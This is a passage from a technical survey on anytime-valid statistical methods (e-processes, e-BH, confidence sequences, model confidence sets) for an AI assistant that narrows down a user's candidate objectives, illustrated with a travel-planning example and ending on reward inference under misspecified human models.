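*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) lets the learner return to a hypothesis it kept earlier and reject it once other rejections have relaxed the threshold. Its online e-BH procedure limits the expected value of the highest share of false rejections ever reached, so it remains valid whenever the company stops. It never reverses a rejection, since undoing a change to a website, for example, takes time and money. The travel company, however, repairs mistakes by reversing rejections. *Feedback-Enhanced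 Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) fits this case better in one respect, because its method uses feedback to recover some of the error budget for later tests.

The company may also choose whom to question next based on earlier answers. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) studies this kind of adaptive sampling, with drug candidates as its example. Adaptive sampling makes the p-values depend on each other even if the observations are independent. To keep the FDR below δ, the company then has to run BH at a level of about δ/ln(16/δ), which is 0.87% for δ = 5%. With e-BH it can use the full 5%, however it chooses the questions and whenever it stops.

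### What the e-closure principle adds

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, extended closed testing to the FDR, and the 2026 paper by Xu, Solari and colleagues merges that work with a parallel paper. Their e-closure principle assigns an e-value e_S to every set S of hypotheses that might be exactly the true ones. A learner may reject a set R if, for every such S,

e_S ≥ (share of R that lies in S) / δ.

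For the set of true hypotheses, this makes the share of discoveries that are false at most δ times an e-value. An e-value has expected value at most 1, so the expected share is at most δ. Conversely, every procedure that controls the FDR has this form for some choice of e-values.

Writing existing procedures in this form shows where they are needlessly strict. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, constructs a version of BH that never rejects fewer hypotheses than the original. On one dataset of 4,289 p-values, it rejects 801 hypotheses at the 5% level, while BH rejects 767. The gains are largest when most of the hypotheses are false, as is usual in a list of candidate objectives. However, Goeman notes that the new method can reject hypotheses with p-values above δ, so it lacks the property that made BH safe for a single true objective.

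The same happens with e-BH. Suppose three candidates have e-values of 60, 39 and 11. The e-BH thresholds are 60, 30 and 20, so e-BH discards the first two. The closed version also discards the third, because discarding all three only requires each e-value to be at least 6.7, each pair to average at least 13.3 and the three together to average at least 20. A true objective's e-value can reach 6.7 with probability up to 15%, three times the intended limit.

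If the learner also uses the fact that exactly one candidate is true, the only sets S to consider are single candidates. The condition then requires every discarded candidate to have an e-value of at least 1/(δr), where r is the number discarded. Since the constant 1 is always a valid e-value, at δ = 0.05 the learner may discard any 20 or more candidates without data. The characterisation therefore counts rejecting every candidate as a valid FDR procedure.

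E-closure also lets a researcher choose the error measure after seeing the data, and the level too if the e-values don't depend on it. Xu, Solari and colleagues suggest controlling the FDR when there are many rejections and the FWER when there are few. This is the wrong way round for a single true objective, because FDR control protects it least when the learner discards many candidates.

Another of their results is more useful: if a learner has a collection of sets that it may reject under simultaneous FDR control, the hypotheses that it could reject as single-element sets together have family-wise error control at the same δ. With one true objective, these are the candidates with e-values of at least 20. A learner could delete them permanently. It could ignore the other candidates in its FDR set when choosing its next questions, but still include them in every worst-case choice.

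## Testing after every answer with e-processes

An assistant that recomputes its p-values after every answer and never stops will eventually discard the true objective. With e-processes, it can check after every answer and stop at any time, and the probability of discarding the true objective stays at or below δ. However, it usually needs more evidence to rule out an objective at any given point than a single planned test would.

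### Betting over many rounds

Chugg and colleagues extend their one-dollar bet to many rounds. A sceptic who doubts a candidate objective starts with one dollar. Before each answer, she chooses a bet that would not make money on average if the candidate were true, and stakes everything she has. Her capital after t answers is the product of the first t payoffs.

If every bet is exactly fair under the candidate, her capital is a martingale: its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. If some bets are worse than fair, it is a supermartingale, whose expected next value is at most its present value. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, define the more general e-process. It is a sequence of nonnegative numbers E_1, E_2, ..., each computed from the answers so far, with

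expected value of E_τ ≤ 1 if the tested hypothesis is true

for every stopping time τ, which is any rule for stopping that uses only the answers already seen. The sceptic's capital qualifies because no rule for quitting makes a fair game profitable.

A separate e-value for each answer would not be enough. Suppose the sceptic bets a new dollar on each answer and gets back either 7/3 or 3/7 of it. Each payoff is an e-value, but she is certain to get 7/3 eventually, and if she stops when she first does, the expected value at that stopping time is 7/3. An e-process prevents this by multiplying the payoffs together, so that earlier losses still count.

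The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939:

P(E_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose the sceptic quits when her capital reaches 1/δ, or after T answers if it hasn't. Her expected final capital is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality she reaches the threshold with probability at most δ. This holds for every T, so it also holds with no limit on the number of answers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues base a guardrail for AI systems on the same inequality.

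The likelihood ratio of a fixed rival to the tested candidate is an e-process. After every answer, the travel assistant can therefore apply the earlier rule of discarding a candidate when a rival leads it by four matches. The probability that the true objective ever falls four matches behind a given rival is at most (3/7)^4, or 3.4%, however many questions the assistant asks.

### The prior divided by the posterior

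The assistant doesn't know which rival to bet on, but it can split its dollar among all the candidates. Let π_0(i) be candidate i's prior probability, π_t(i) its posterior probability after t answers, and p_i(x) the probability that it gives to the answers x. Bayes' rule says that

π_t(i) = π_0(i) · p_i(x) / m(x), where m(x) is the sum over all candidates j of π_0(j) · p_j(x).

Rearranging gives

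π_0(i) / π_t(i) = m(x) / p_i(x).

The right-hand side is a likelihood ratio comparing the prior-weighted average of all the candidates with candidate i, so the left-hand side is an e-process for candidate i. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove this for any prior that gives every candidate some probability. Suppose we eliminate a candidate when its posterior falls to δ times its prior. By Ville's inequality, if the human model is right, the probability of ever eliminating the true objective is at most δ.

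The surviving sets form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains the correct objective. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that intersecting each set with the earlier ones keeps this guarantee, so the assistant can delete candidates permanently. Their examples involve drawing balls from an urn, and applying the result to objectives only requires replacing the urn's possible contents with candidate objectives.

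The assistant may also choose its questions in any way. Suppose candidate i predicts option A on the next question with probability a, and the average prediction over candidates, weighted by their current posteriors, is b. The e-process is multiplied by b/a if the answer is A and by (1 − b)/(1 − a) otherwise. This factor is a likelihood ratio, so its expected value is 1 if candidate i is true, whatever the question. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) gives the same guarantee for learning an unknown function, whatever rule picks the next measurement.

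The argument requires a to be right given everything that came before. This fails if a tired user repeats the same mistake for a whole session. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) handles this kind of dependence by treating each group of related outcomes as one observation and updating only when the group is complete.

The rule must compare each candidate's posterior with its prior. A rule that deleted every candidate with a posterior below 5% would delete all 1,000 travel candidates before the first question, since each starts at 0.1%. If the prior gives the true objective only one chance in a million, the assistant still discards it only when its posterior falls to one in 20 million. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas find that a badly chosen prior makes the sets wider but leaves them valid. *The E-Posterior* (Grünwald, 2023) weights each candidate by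 the reciprocal of the ratio instead of comparing the ratio with a threshold.

### Ten answers by hand

This example reuses the four travel candidates, each with a prior of 0.25, and assumes that the person wants a night's sleep. The table shows an invented run of ten answers. The middle columns count each candidate's matches so far, and the last two give the prior divided by the posterior.

| Answer | Sleep | Short journey | Few changes | Low price | E-process against "low price" | E-process against "sleep" |
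| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.78 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.56 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.44 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5.37 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10.4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5.37 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10.4 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 22.1 | 0.32 |

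On the first question, two candidates gave the person's answer a probability of 0.7 and two gave it 0.3, for an average of 0.5. "Low price" gave it 0.3, so the e-process against "low price" rises to 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and its posterior falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The eighth answer favours "low price" and halves the e-process against it. After the tenth answer, the e-process passes 20 and the assistant discards "low price", whose posterior of 0.011 is now below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The other wrong candidates remain for now, with e-processes of 1.7 and 4.1.

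A single test planned for exactly ten answers would have given "low price" a p-value of 0.011. The reciprocal of an e-process is also a valid p-value, and here it is 0.045. This result is weaker, but the e-process lets the assistant test after each of the ten answers and keep testing afterwards.

### How many answers a wrong candidate costs

Suppose a wrong candidate disagrees with the true objective on every question, so that each answer adds 0.34 nats of evidence against it on average. To rule it out, the assistant's capital must grow from 1 to 20, which takes ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If the assistant knew the true objective and bet only on that, it would need about 3.0/0.34, or 9, answers. *SLICE* (2026) calls this kind of bet an oracle, because it requires the parameter that the learner is trying to find.

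With 1,000 equally likely candidates, only a thousandth of the dollar is on the true objective. Even if all the other bets lose everything, the total reaches 20 once that thousandth has grown 20,000-fold. This takes (ln 20 + ln 1,000)/0.34, or about 29 answers. An unnecessary Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000 and the number of answers needed to about 50.

These divisions ignore the fact that matches come in whole numbers. The true objective's lead grows by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 matches per answer, which gives the exact averages in the last column:

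| Bet and threshold | Evidence needed (nats) | Estimated answers | Lead needed | Average answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on the true objective, threshold 20 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 4 | 10 |
| Spread over 1,000 candidates, threshold 20 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 12 | 30 |
| Spread over 1,000 candidates, threshold 20,000 | 16.8 | 49.6 | 20 | 50 |

A longer list of candidates still reduces power, even though the error level needs no correction. Power depends on how much of the sceptic's money is bet on a rival that predicts well, and with more rivals there is less to bet on each.

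The extra ln 1,000 is an upper limit, because other bets may win too. Suppose a wrong candidate agrees with the truth on half the questions. It is guaranteed to be removed after about 58 answers. But if the 1,000 candidates split evenly on each question, their average prediction is close to 50–50. That is enough to outscore the wrong candidate, whose predictions are stated at 70% confidence but are right 50% of the time. The gap is 0.087 nats per answer, which removes the candidate after about 34 answers.

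The assistant can also bet on a candidate's match rate without naming a rival. This rules out bad candidates quickly but takes longer for nearly correct ones. A candidate that agrees with the correct objective on 90% of questions matches 66% of the answers, and distinguishing that from the correct objective's 70% takes about 800 answers. Betting on specific rivals takes at most about 290. Splitting the money equally between the two kinds of bet lowers log wealth by at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, compared with using only the better one.

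Corrected e-processes can be very conservative. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulated a trial of six drug doses in which none worked. Separate e-processes with a Bonferroni correction raised a false alarm in 0.80% of runs, compared with 4.78% for a joint test at the trial's planned end. The correction is useful in that trial because all six null hypotheses can be true at once.

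### Lower bounds from Wald and from information theory

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, stops when a likelihood ratio crosses an upper or a lower threshold. No test with the same or smaller error rates needs fewer observations on average (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). Without the lower threshold, the test never accepts the tested hypothesis, but among tests with the same actual error rate, it still needs the fewest observations on average to reject a false one. The travel assistant's bet on a known rival is a test of this one-sided kind. Any test that is certain to remove the wrong candidate eventually must use at least ln(1/δ)/0.34, or 8.8, answers on average.

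The assistant needs 10 because its capital overshoots the threshold, reaching 29.6 when 20 is enough. Fischer and Ramdas use part of this excess to reduce losses. When the rival leads by three, the capital is 12.7, and another win would raise it to 29.6. Their test caps it at 20, so the capital can fall to 9.6 instead of 5.4 if the next answer goes against the rival. A win after that raises the capital from 9.6 to 20, when the rival leads by only three. The improved test never stops later than the original and keeps the 5% guarantee.

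Finding the true objective is harder than removing one wrong candidate. Only one of the 999 wrong candidates can predict the opposite answer from the true objective on every A-or-B question, because two that did would make identical predictions. An answer with a 30% error rate gives at most 0.082 nats of information about which candidate is true. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates with a 5% chance of error takes at least 6.4 nats. The assistant therefore needs at least 77 answers on average, whichever questions it asks.

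### Choosing informative questions

The choice of questions matters most when candidates are nearly alike. If two candidates disagree on only a tenth of the possible questions, removing the wrong one takes up to about 290 answers to random questions. Asking only questions on which they disagree reduces this to 29.

Asking about strong preferences also helps, because people make fewer mistakes about them. If the assistant can find questions on which the two candidates favour opposite options with probability 0.9 each, an answer gives 0.8 · ln 9, or 1.76 nats, on average, and about six answers are enough instead of 29. If every question is like this, the information bound for identifying the true objective falls from 77 answers to about 17.

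In 1959, Herman Chernoff proposed a general scheme for choosing experiments. As *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) describes it, the learner picks the action that best separates the currently most likely hypothesis from all the alternatives. The scheme approaches optimal performance as the penalty for a wrong decision grows. The paper criticizes this notion of optimality for neglecting the number of hypotheses, which matters a great deal for an assistant with 1,000 candidate objectives and a modest accuracy target.

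Chernoff's proof also assumes that every available action distinguishes every pair of hypotheses. Travel questions violate this assumption because two candidates often favour the same option. If the leading candidate is wrong, questions designed around it may never separate it from the true one. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes the assumption with a modified test that occasionally picks an action at random. The assistant can guard against the same problem with only a few random questions. Poor questions do not raise its probability of eliminating the correct candidate, but they can leave a false one in place indefinitely.

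Research on best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options, shows how much the fastest methods rely on the true score function being among the candidates. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that has a list of possible score functions for n options and can query any option's score without noise. The learner only has to discard enough functions to settle which option is best. On some problems, it needs a constant number of queries if it may assume the list contains the true function, but a number roughly proportional to n/ln n if it must also succeed when the best function on the list gets one score wrong. Protecting an assistant that learns objectives against an incomplete list could require a similar increase in queries.

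### Eliminating policies as data arrive

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) applies anytime-valid elimination to policies, which are rules for choosing actions. An analyst wants to know which of m alternative policies would have the highest average reward, but cannot change the policy that the system already runs. The system might be a website that shows users different messages about misinformation.

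For each alternative, the analyst reweights the recorded rewards by how much more or less often that alternative would have taken each recorded action, then uses them to build a confidence sequence for its average reward at error level δ/m. The analyst eliminates an alternative when its upper bound falls below another alternative's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the analyst never eliminates an optimal policy, however often they check. Dividing by m is necessary for the same reason as in De Heide's pairwise comparisons.

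If one policy is best by a gap Δ, the number of observations needed to single it out is of order

(ln m + ln ln(1/Δ)) / Δ².

The ln m term triples when the number of policies, m, rises from 10 to 1,000, while halving the gap roughly quadruples the total amount of data needed. Molitor applied the method to a large experiment on reducing online misinformation, using it to track the evidence about the best policy as data accumulated.

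The method needs no model of the human, because it measures rewards directly. But it requires the running system to have some chance of taking every action that an alternative would take. It therefore cannot assess a policy whose distinctive action has never been tried, which is often the case that matters when actions are irreversible. It also assumes that average rewards stay constant over time.

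### The loss of power and how to reduce it

Critics object that e-processes are less likely to detect a wrong candidate than ordinary tests of the same size. In the travel example, an ordinary test on a batch of 17 discriminating answers removes the wrong candidate with probability 96%. An e-process that bets on the right rival removes it within 17 answers with probability 87%, and the assistant must be ready to ask up to 24 questions to raise that to 95%. But the e-process needs only 10 answers on average, while the batch test always needs 17.

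The loss of power can be much larger when the learner has to discover the rival. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 normally distributed observations, where the standard test has 91% power, a sequential test that knows the alternative has 79%, and one that estimates the alternative along the way has 47%. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a similar gap in their simulation, 90% against 44%, and say that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample size to match a classical test.

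The loss is not always this large. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used simulated results to test an anytime-valid method for ranking AI models. With 2,000 test items and 13 real differences between models, a one-off test using Holm's procedure found 12.98 of the differences on average, and the anytime-valid method found 12.79 despite checking 200 times.

If there is a natural last question, the assistant can avoid most of the loss. Koning and van Meer start with any valid test planned for N observations. After each observation, they compute the probability that the planned test will reject the hypothesis, assuming the hypothesis is true. This sequence of probabilities is anytime-valid and gives the same result as the planned test at N.

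For "low price", the planned test rejects if there are at most eight matches in 17 answers. Before any answers, the probability of rejection is 4.0%. After the ten answers in the table, three of which match, it is 67%. It reaches 100% at the ninth mismatch, because at most eight matches are then possible. The assistant can discard the candidate then, which gives exactly the same error rates as the batch test with about 13 answers on average instead of 17.

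Holmes and Walker stop somewhat earlier, once the predicted probability of rejection passes a high threshold, and they set that threshold by simulation to keep the overall error rate at δ. Their method needs a maximum sample about 2% larger than the classical test's to match its power, but when the hypothesis is false, it typically cuts the average number of observations by about a quarter.

Both methods require a planned maximum number of answers. Koning and van Meer show how to continue past it by using the current probability of rejection as the error level for a new test, but the design is still built around one planned end point.

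Confidence sequences do well among methods that need no such date. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) examined software that samples a system until its estimate is precise enough. Most earlier tools recomputed a fixed-sample interval until it looked narrow enough, which invalidated their guarantees. The paper's new tool uses confidence sequences and needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, although better sampling and a new test also contributed to this reduction.

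### The choice of bets and unknown error rates

A further objection is that the result depends on the chosen bets. A sceptic who never bets keeps exactly one dollar, which is a valid e-process that never eliminates anything. Two assistants with the same answers but different priors can therefore end up with different surviving sets. The choice of prior affects how many false candidates remain, but the limit on the risk of eliminating the true objective holds for both assistants. If the sceptic uses the prior-to-posterior ratio, the logarithm of its wealth is lower than it would be from betting everything on the true objective by at most the logarithm of one over that objective's prior.

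For a candidate that specifies the exact probability of every answer, checking after every answer does not reduce growth, because the likelihood ratio against a given rival has the largest expected logarithm at every number of answers. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (Corenflos, 2026) shows that this can fail when a hypothesis covers many distributions. In an example with normally distributed data and an unknown mean, any e-process must at some point fall behind the best e-value for that sample size, by a gap that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size. This growth is very slow. If the alternative has half the standard deviation of the null hypothesis, the gap's leading term is 1.4 nats at 1,000 observations and 2.0 at a million.

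A candidate objective covers many distributions if the assistant doesn't know how often the person makes mistakes. The assistant can treat each combination of an objective and an accuracy rate (60%, 70%, 80% or 90%) as a separate candidate, and discard an objective only after rejecting all four versions. If one of the four rates is right, the true objective still survives with probability at least 1 − δ. But to discard a wrong objective, the assistant now has to reject even its 60% version. If the person's real accuracy is 70%, an answer that separates the true objective from a wrong one gives only 0.18 nats of evidence against that version, so removing a wrong objective can take about 61 answers instead of 29.

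## Keeping the best candidates when none is exactly right

The guarantees so far protect only the true objective, so they don't help if it is missing from the list. Suppose the travel assistant's user weighs price, speed and sleep together, while each candidate considers only one of them. The best candidate might then match 60% of the answers, not the 70% it predicts. An assistant that tests match rates, and happens to bet on 60%, gains 0.023 nats per answer against this candidate and discards it after about 130 answers. It discards the worse candidates sooner, so the surviving set ends up empty. This is a useful warning, but it leaves the assistant with no candidates for its worst-case choice.

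Tests that compare candidates only with each other can discard the better one when neither is exactly right. Suppose the person sides with "night's sleep" on 51% of the questions that separate it from "short journey", and the assistant discards whichever candidate first falls four matching answers behind. The assistant decides after about 16 questions on average, and 46% of the time it discards "night's sleep", the better candidate. If one candidate were the true objective, the same rule would discard it at most 3.4% of the time.

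*Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) gives a similar example. Two candidates predict that a coin lands heads 25% or 75% of the time, and the real rate is so slightly above 50% that the data can't show which candidate is better. A standard test uses whichever candidate fits half the data better as the rival, then compares likelihoods on the other half. The worse candidate becomes the rival about half the time, and in about half of those cases it fits the other half of the data much better. With enough data, the test discards the better candidate about a quarter of the time, however small the allowed error rate δ is. The paper's remedy is to test whether a candidate fits at least as well as its rival, instead of whether it produced the data.

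### The model confidence set

Economists had already developed a method that judges models by their relative performance. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) does not assume that any model is true. The user chooses a loss function, which scores each model's errors, and the best models are those with the lowest expected loss. The travel assistant could use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of an option and the outcome (1 if the person picks it, 0 if not). A candidate that gives its favoured option a 70% probability has a loss of 0.09 (0.3²) if the person picks that option and 0.49 (0.7²) if not.

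The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they have equal expected losses. If the test rejects equality at level δ, the procedure removes the model that performed worst relative to its statistical uncertainty and tests the rest. It stops the first time the test does not reject. With enough data, the procedure removes every inferior model before it removes any of the best. The models that then remain have equal expected losses, so the next test rejects equality with probability at most δ. Errors do not build up over the many tests, because the procedure removes one of the best models only if this particular test wrongly rejects.

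With little data, the set stays large, which Hansen and colleagues regard as a strength. But the guarantee holds only approximately, and only in large samples. It also requires the expected differences in loss to stay constant and the analyst to fix the sample size in advance. An assistant that learns from its user every day meets neither requirement.

### Three meanings of "best"

Arnold and colleagues used e-processes to remove these restrictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, their sets contain all the best candidates at every time, no matter how often the analyst checks. But without the assumption of constant differences, "best" needs a more careful definition.

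Let μ_ij,t be the expected loss of candidate i minus that of candidate j on answer t, given everything that happened before, and let Δ_ij,t be the average of these differences over the first t answers. A candidate i can be:

- best at every step, if μ_ij,t ≤ 0 for every rival j and every t;
- best on average at all times, if Δ_ij,t ≤ 0 for every rival j and every t;
- best on average so far, if Δ_ij,t ≤ 0 for every rival j at the current t.

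The first condition implies the second, and the second implies the third. There is always a candidate that is best on average so far, but there may be none that meets either stricter condition. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is ideal from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some rivals on Sundays. No forecaster is best at every step, but this one is best on average at all times.

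The example depends on the order of the days. If the first day had been a Sunday, the forecaster would have started behind, and nobody would have been best on average at all times. The same problem can arise with a travel candidate that predicts long trips well and day trips badly. The assistant can avoid it by drawing its questions at random from a fixed pool. If the person's values are stable, each candidate then has the same expected loss on every draw, and the candidate with the lowest expected loss is best at every step.

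When every candidate is wrong somewhere, which questions the assistant asks helps decide which candidate is best, so it can no longer choose its questions freely.

### From pairwise bets to a surviving set

The construction for the strictest target begins with a bet on each pair of candidates. To test whether "low price" predicts at least as well as "night's sleep", a sceptic's capital after t answers is the product of the factors

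1 + λ · (loss of "low price" − loss of "night's sleep"),

where λ sets the size of the bet. If "low price" is at least as good at every step, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the capital is an e-process. On a question where the two disagree, their Brier losses differ by 0.4. With the default bet size that Arnold and colleagues suggest, an answer against "low price" multiplies the capital by 1.25, and an answer in its favour multiplies it by 0.75.

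If the person sides with "night's sleep" on 70% of these questions, the capital grows by 0.07 nats per answer and takes about 43 answers to reach 20. The likelihood ratio needed only about nine answers because it assumed that the correct candidate matches each answer with probability exactly 70%. The new bet doesn't need this assumption. Dropping it also protects the better of two nearly equal candidates. In the 51% example, the assistant now discards "night's sleep" with probability at most δ, but even a bet of ideal size would need about 15,000 questions to discard "short journey".

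The second step averages a candidate's e-processes over all its rivals, which gives an e-process for the hypothesis that the candidate is at least as good as every rival. With 1,000 candidates, if only one rival beats a candidate, the e-process for that pair has to reach about 20,000 before the method rules out the candidate, which takes about 142 answers. Usually many rivals beat a bad candidate, so the method rules it out sooner.

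The third step adjusts for the possibility that several candidates are equally good, using closed testing. A candidate's adjusted value is the lowest average e-value among all the groups of candidates that include it. Suppose the four travel candidates have these made-up values after the second step:

| Candidate | Average over rivals | Adjusted value | Result at δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
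| Wants a low price | 90 | 30.6 | Discard |
| Wants few changes | 30 | 10.7 | Keep |
| Wants a short journey | 2 | 1.1 | Keep |
| Wants a night's sleep | 0.2 | 0.2 | Keep |

The threshold is again 1/δ, or 20. The assistant keeps "few changes" because its average with "short journey" and "night's sleep" is only 10.7. If the assistant knew that exactly one candidate was best, it could skip the adjustment and discard "few changes" as well.

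For the second target, the steps are the same, but the size of each bet must stay fixed. Otherwise, a sceptic could bet more on Sundays and make money against the Sunday forecaster, even though that forecaster is best on average. For the third target, Arnold and colleagues build a joint confidence region for all the average differences so far. They drop a candidate when the region implies that it has been worse on average than some rival.

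### Simulations and weather forecasts

Arnold and colleagues simulated 49 forecasters who predict the next value of a random series. One is ideal, and the others have different biases or misjudge the uncertainty. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.1, the surviving set kept the ideal forecaster in all 1,000 runs and ended with 8.4 forecasters on average. When the ideal forecaster did worse on Sundays, the set for the second target still always kept it and ended with about ten forecasters.

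They also ran the older method after each observation. It kept smaller sets but retained the ideal forecaster in only about 80% of runs, below the guaranteed 90%. Hansen and colleagues designed it for one analysis at the end, so the shortfall reflects repeated use, not a fault in the original guarantee. The new method's guarantee allowed it to lose the ideal forecaster in up to 10% of runs, but it never did, so it probably kept more inferior forecasters than necessary.

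A case study on wind gusts used the third target to compare nine forecasting methods at 166 German weather stations from 2016 to 2023. The methods were the raw output of a weather model and eight ways of correcting it. The German weather service changed the model substantially three times in this period, while the corrections still relied on data from before 2016. At 55 stations, methods that had dropped out came back towards the end. At another 55, at least one method repeatedly left and returned. At the Kiel lighthouse, three methods dropped out for long periods and then became competitive again.

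When Arnold and colleagues averaged the losses over all stations, no discarded method ever returned. A company that pools all its users' answers could similarly miss that a discarded objective has become the best one for some users.

### Permanent exclusion and people who change

For the first two targets, the best candidates stay the same, so the assistant can delete candidates permanently, as it could when the list contained the true objective. For the third target, the best candidate can change. Arnold and colleagues prove that permanent deletion then protects only candidates that are best on average at all times.

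In another of their simulations, one of three forecasters gets steadily worse, one has a constant bias, and one improves. The worsening forecaster has the best average performance to date through observation 153, the biased one from 154 to 549, and the improving one from 550 onwards. In the run that the paper plots, the set drops the improving forecaster early and readmits it later. If deletion had been permanent, the set would have lacked that forecaster when it became the best.

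None of these papers discusses human values, but each target has a natural counterpart there:

| Target | Person it suits | Is deletion permanent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at every step | Stable values, and one candidate that predicts best on every kind of question | Yes |
| Best on average at all times | Stable values, and a candidate with occasional weak spots | Yes |
| Best on average so far | Values that may change | No, the assistant must keep scoring every candidate |

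Even the third target adapts slowly when a person's preferences change. Suppose a person cares about price for the first 300 answers, then has a child and cares about sleep instead. If every question separates the two candidates equally well, "low price" remains best on average until answer 600. Until then, the assistant may leave out "night's sleep" without violating the guarantee, even though it describes what the person wants now. Restarting the averages every 100 answers would help, but each restart adds another chance of error.

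Li and Zheng (2025), in *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series*, construct a set of models meant to include the one that will perform best in the next period, which is closer to what an assistant needs when it acts. However, their guarantee covers the long-run share of periods in which the set contains that model, so the set can still miss it in individual periods.

### The best predictor can be a bad guide to action

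A candidate that predicts most answers well may be wrong about the few that matter most. Suppose 5% of the assistant's questions concern irreversible choices. A wrong choice costs the person 1,000 euros there and 10 euros elsewhere, and each mismatch leads to a wrong choice:

| Candidate | Everyday matches | Irreversible matches | All matches | Cost per 100 choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
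| Wants a low price | 70% | 10% | 67.0% | 4,785 euros |
| Wants flexibility | 64% | 90% | 65.3% | 842 euros |

"Low price" is the better predictor, so with enough data the assistant can discard "flexibility" without breaking any guarantee. The person then loses more than five times as much as they would if the assistant acted on "flexibility". Hansen and colleagues point out a similar gap in their study of formulas for US interest rates. Their method finds the formulas that best fit past rates, but does not identify the best policy.

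When the candidates are wrong, their ranking can depend on the loss function used to compare them. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) studies loss functions that are all minimised, on average, by forecasting the true mean. These loss functions all rank two forecasters the same way if both use correct models without estimation error and one has all the information that the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the rankings can differ. In Patton's data on US inflation, professional forecasters beat consumers under squared error, but the order reverses under another loss function from the same family.

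*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends that decision-makers who know how much harm bad forecasts do use a loss function that reflects it. If the assistant multiplies each loss by the harm a mistake would do, "flexibility" becomes the best candidate and is the one protected against being ruled out. But almost all the evidence then comes from the irreversible questions, because the largest possible loss limits the size of the bets. Discarding "low price" takes about 17 answers to those questions, or about 350 answers in total. The assistant also can't use the rescaling from the wind-gust study, because it gives every observation the same maximum influence and would cancel the weighting.

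A harder problem is that the assistant may not know how to weight different errors, because the candidates disagree about which errors are serious. It could build a surviving set for each of several plausible weightings and keep every candidate that appears in at least one set. If one of the weightings is right, the best candidate under it survives with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires no correction for the number of weightings, because only the set for the right weighting has to contain its best candidate, but it leaves a larger surviving set. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) provides a way to check whether one forecast beats another under every suitable loss function, and a candidate that is beaten in this way is safer to discard.

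Setting a hard requirement takes less information about how bad different errors are. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, compare methods that forecast a range for the next outcome. They require the range to contain the outcome often enough, and the best method is the one that meets this requirement with the narrowest ranges. Their procedure drops a method only if the data show that it fails the requirement, or if a method that certainly meets the requirement has narrower ranges. In simulations that included a sudden change and a gradual drift, the procedure kept the best method from start to finish in at least 99.9% of runs.

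The travel assistant could similarly require a candidate to match 80% of the answers about irreversible choices, and compare overall accuracy only among candidates that do. This would rule out "low price" and keep "flexibility". But as Li and Zhu stress, keeping a candidate does not prove that it meets the requirement.

None of these remedies restores the lower bound that justifies the worst-case choice, because that bound holds only if the true objective is in the surviving set. If no candidate on the list accounts for lava, a path across it may count as harmless under every surviving candidate.

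## Inferring rewards from behaviour when the model of the human may be wrong

Value learning can rule out the true objective if its model of the human is wrong, even when the list of candidates is complete. This can happen in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations, or records of what a person did in each situation. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) name the three most common human models in IRL: that people act optimally, that they follow the logit model applied to long-run rewards, and that they seek reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible. Skalse and Abate consider all three too simple for real people.

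### Two objectives with the same evidence

Even when the model of the human is correct, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

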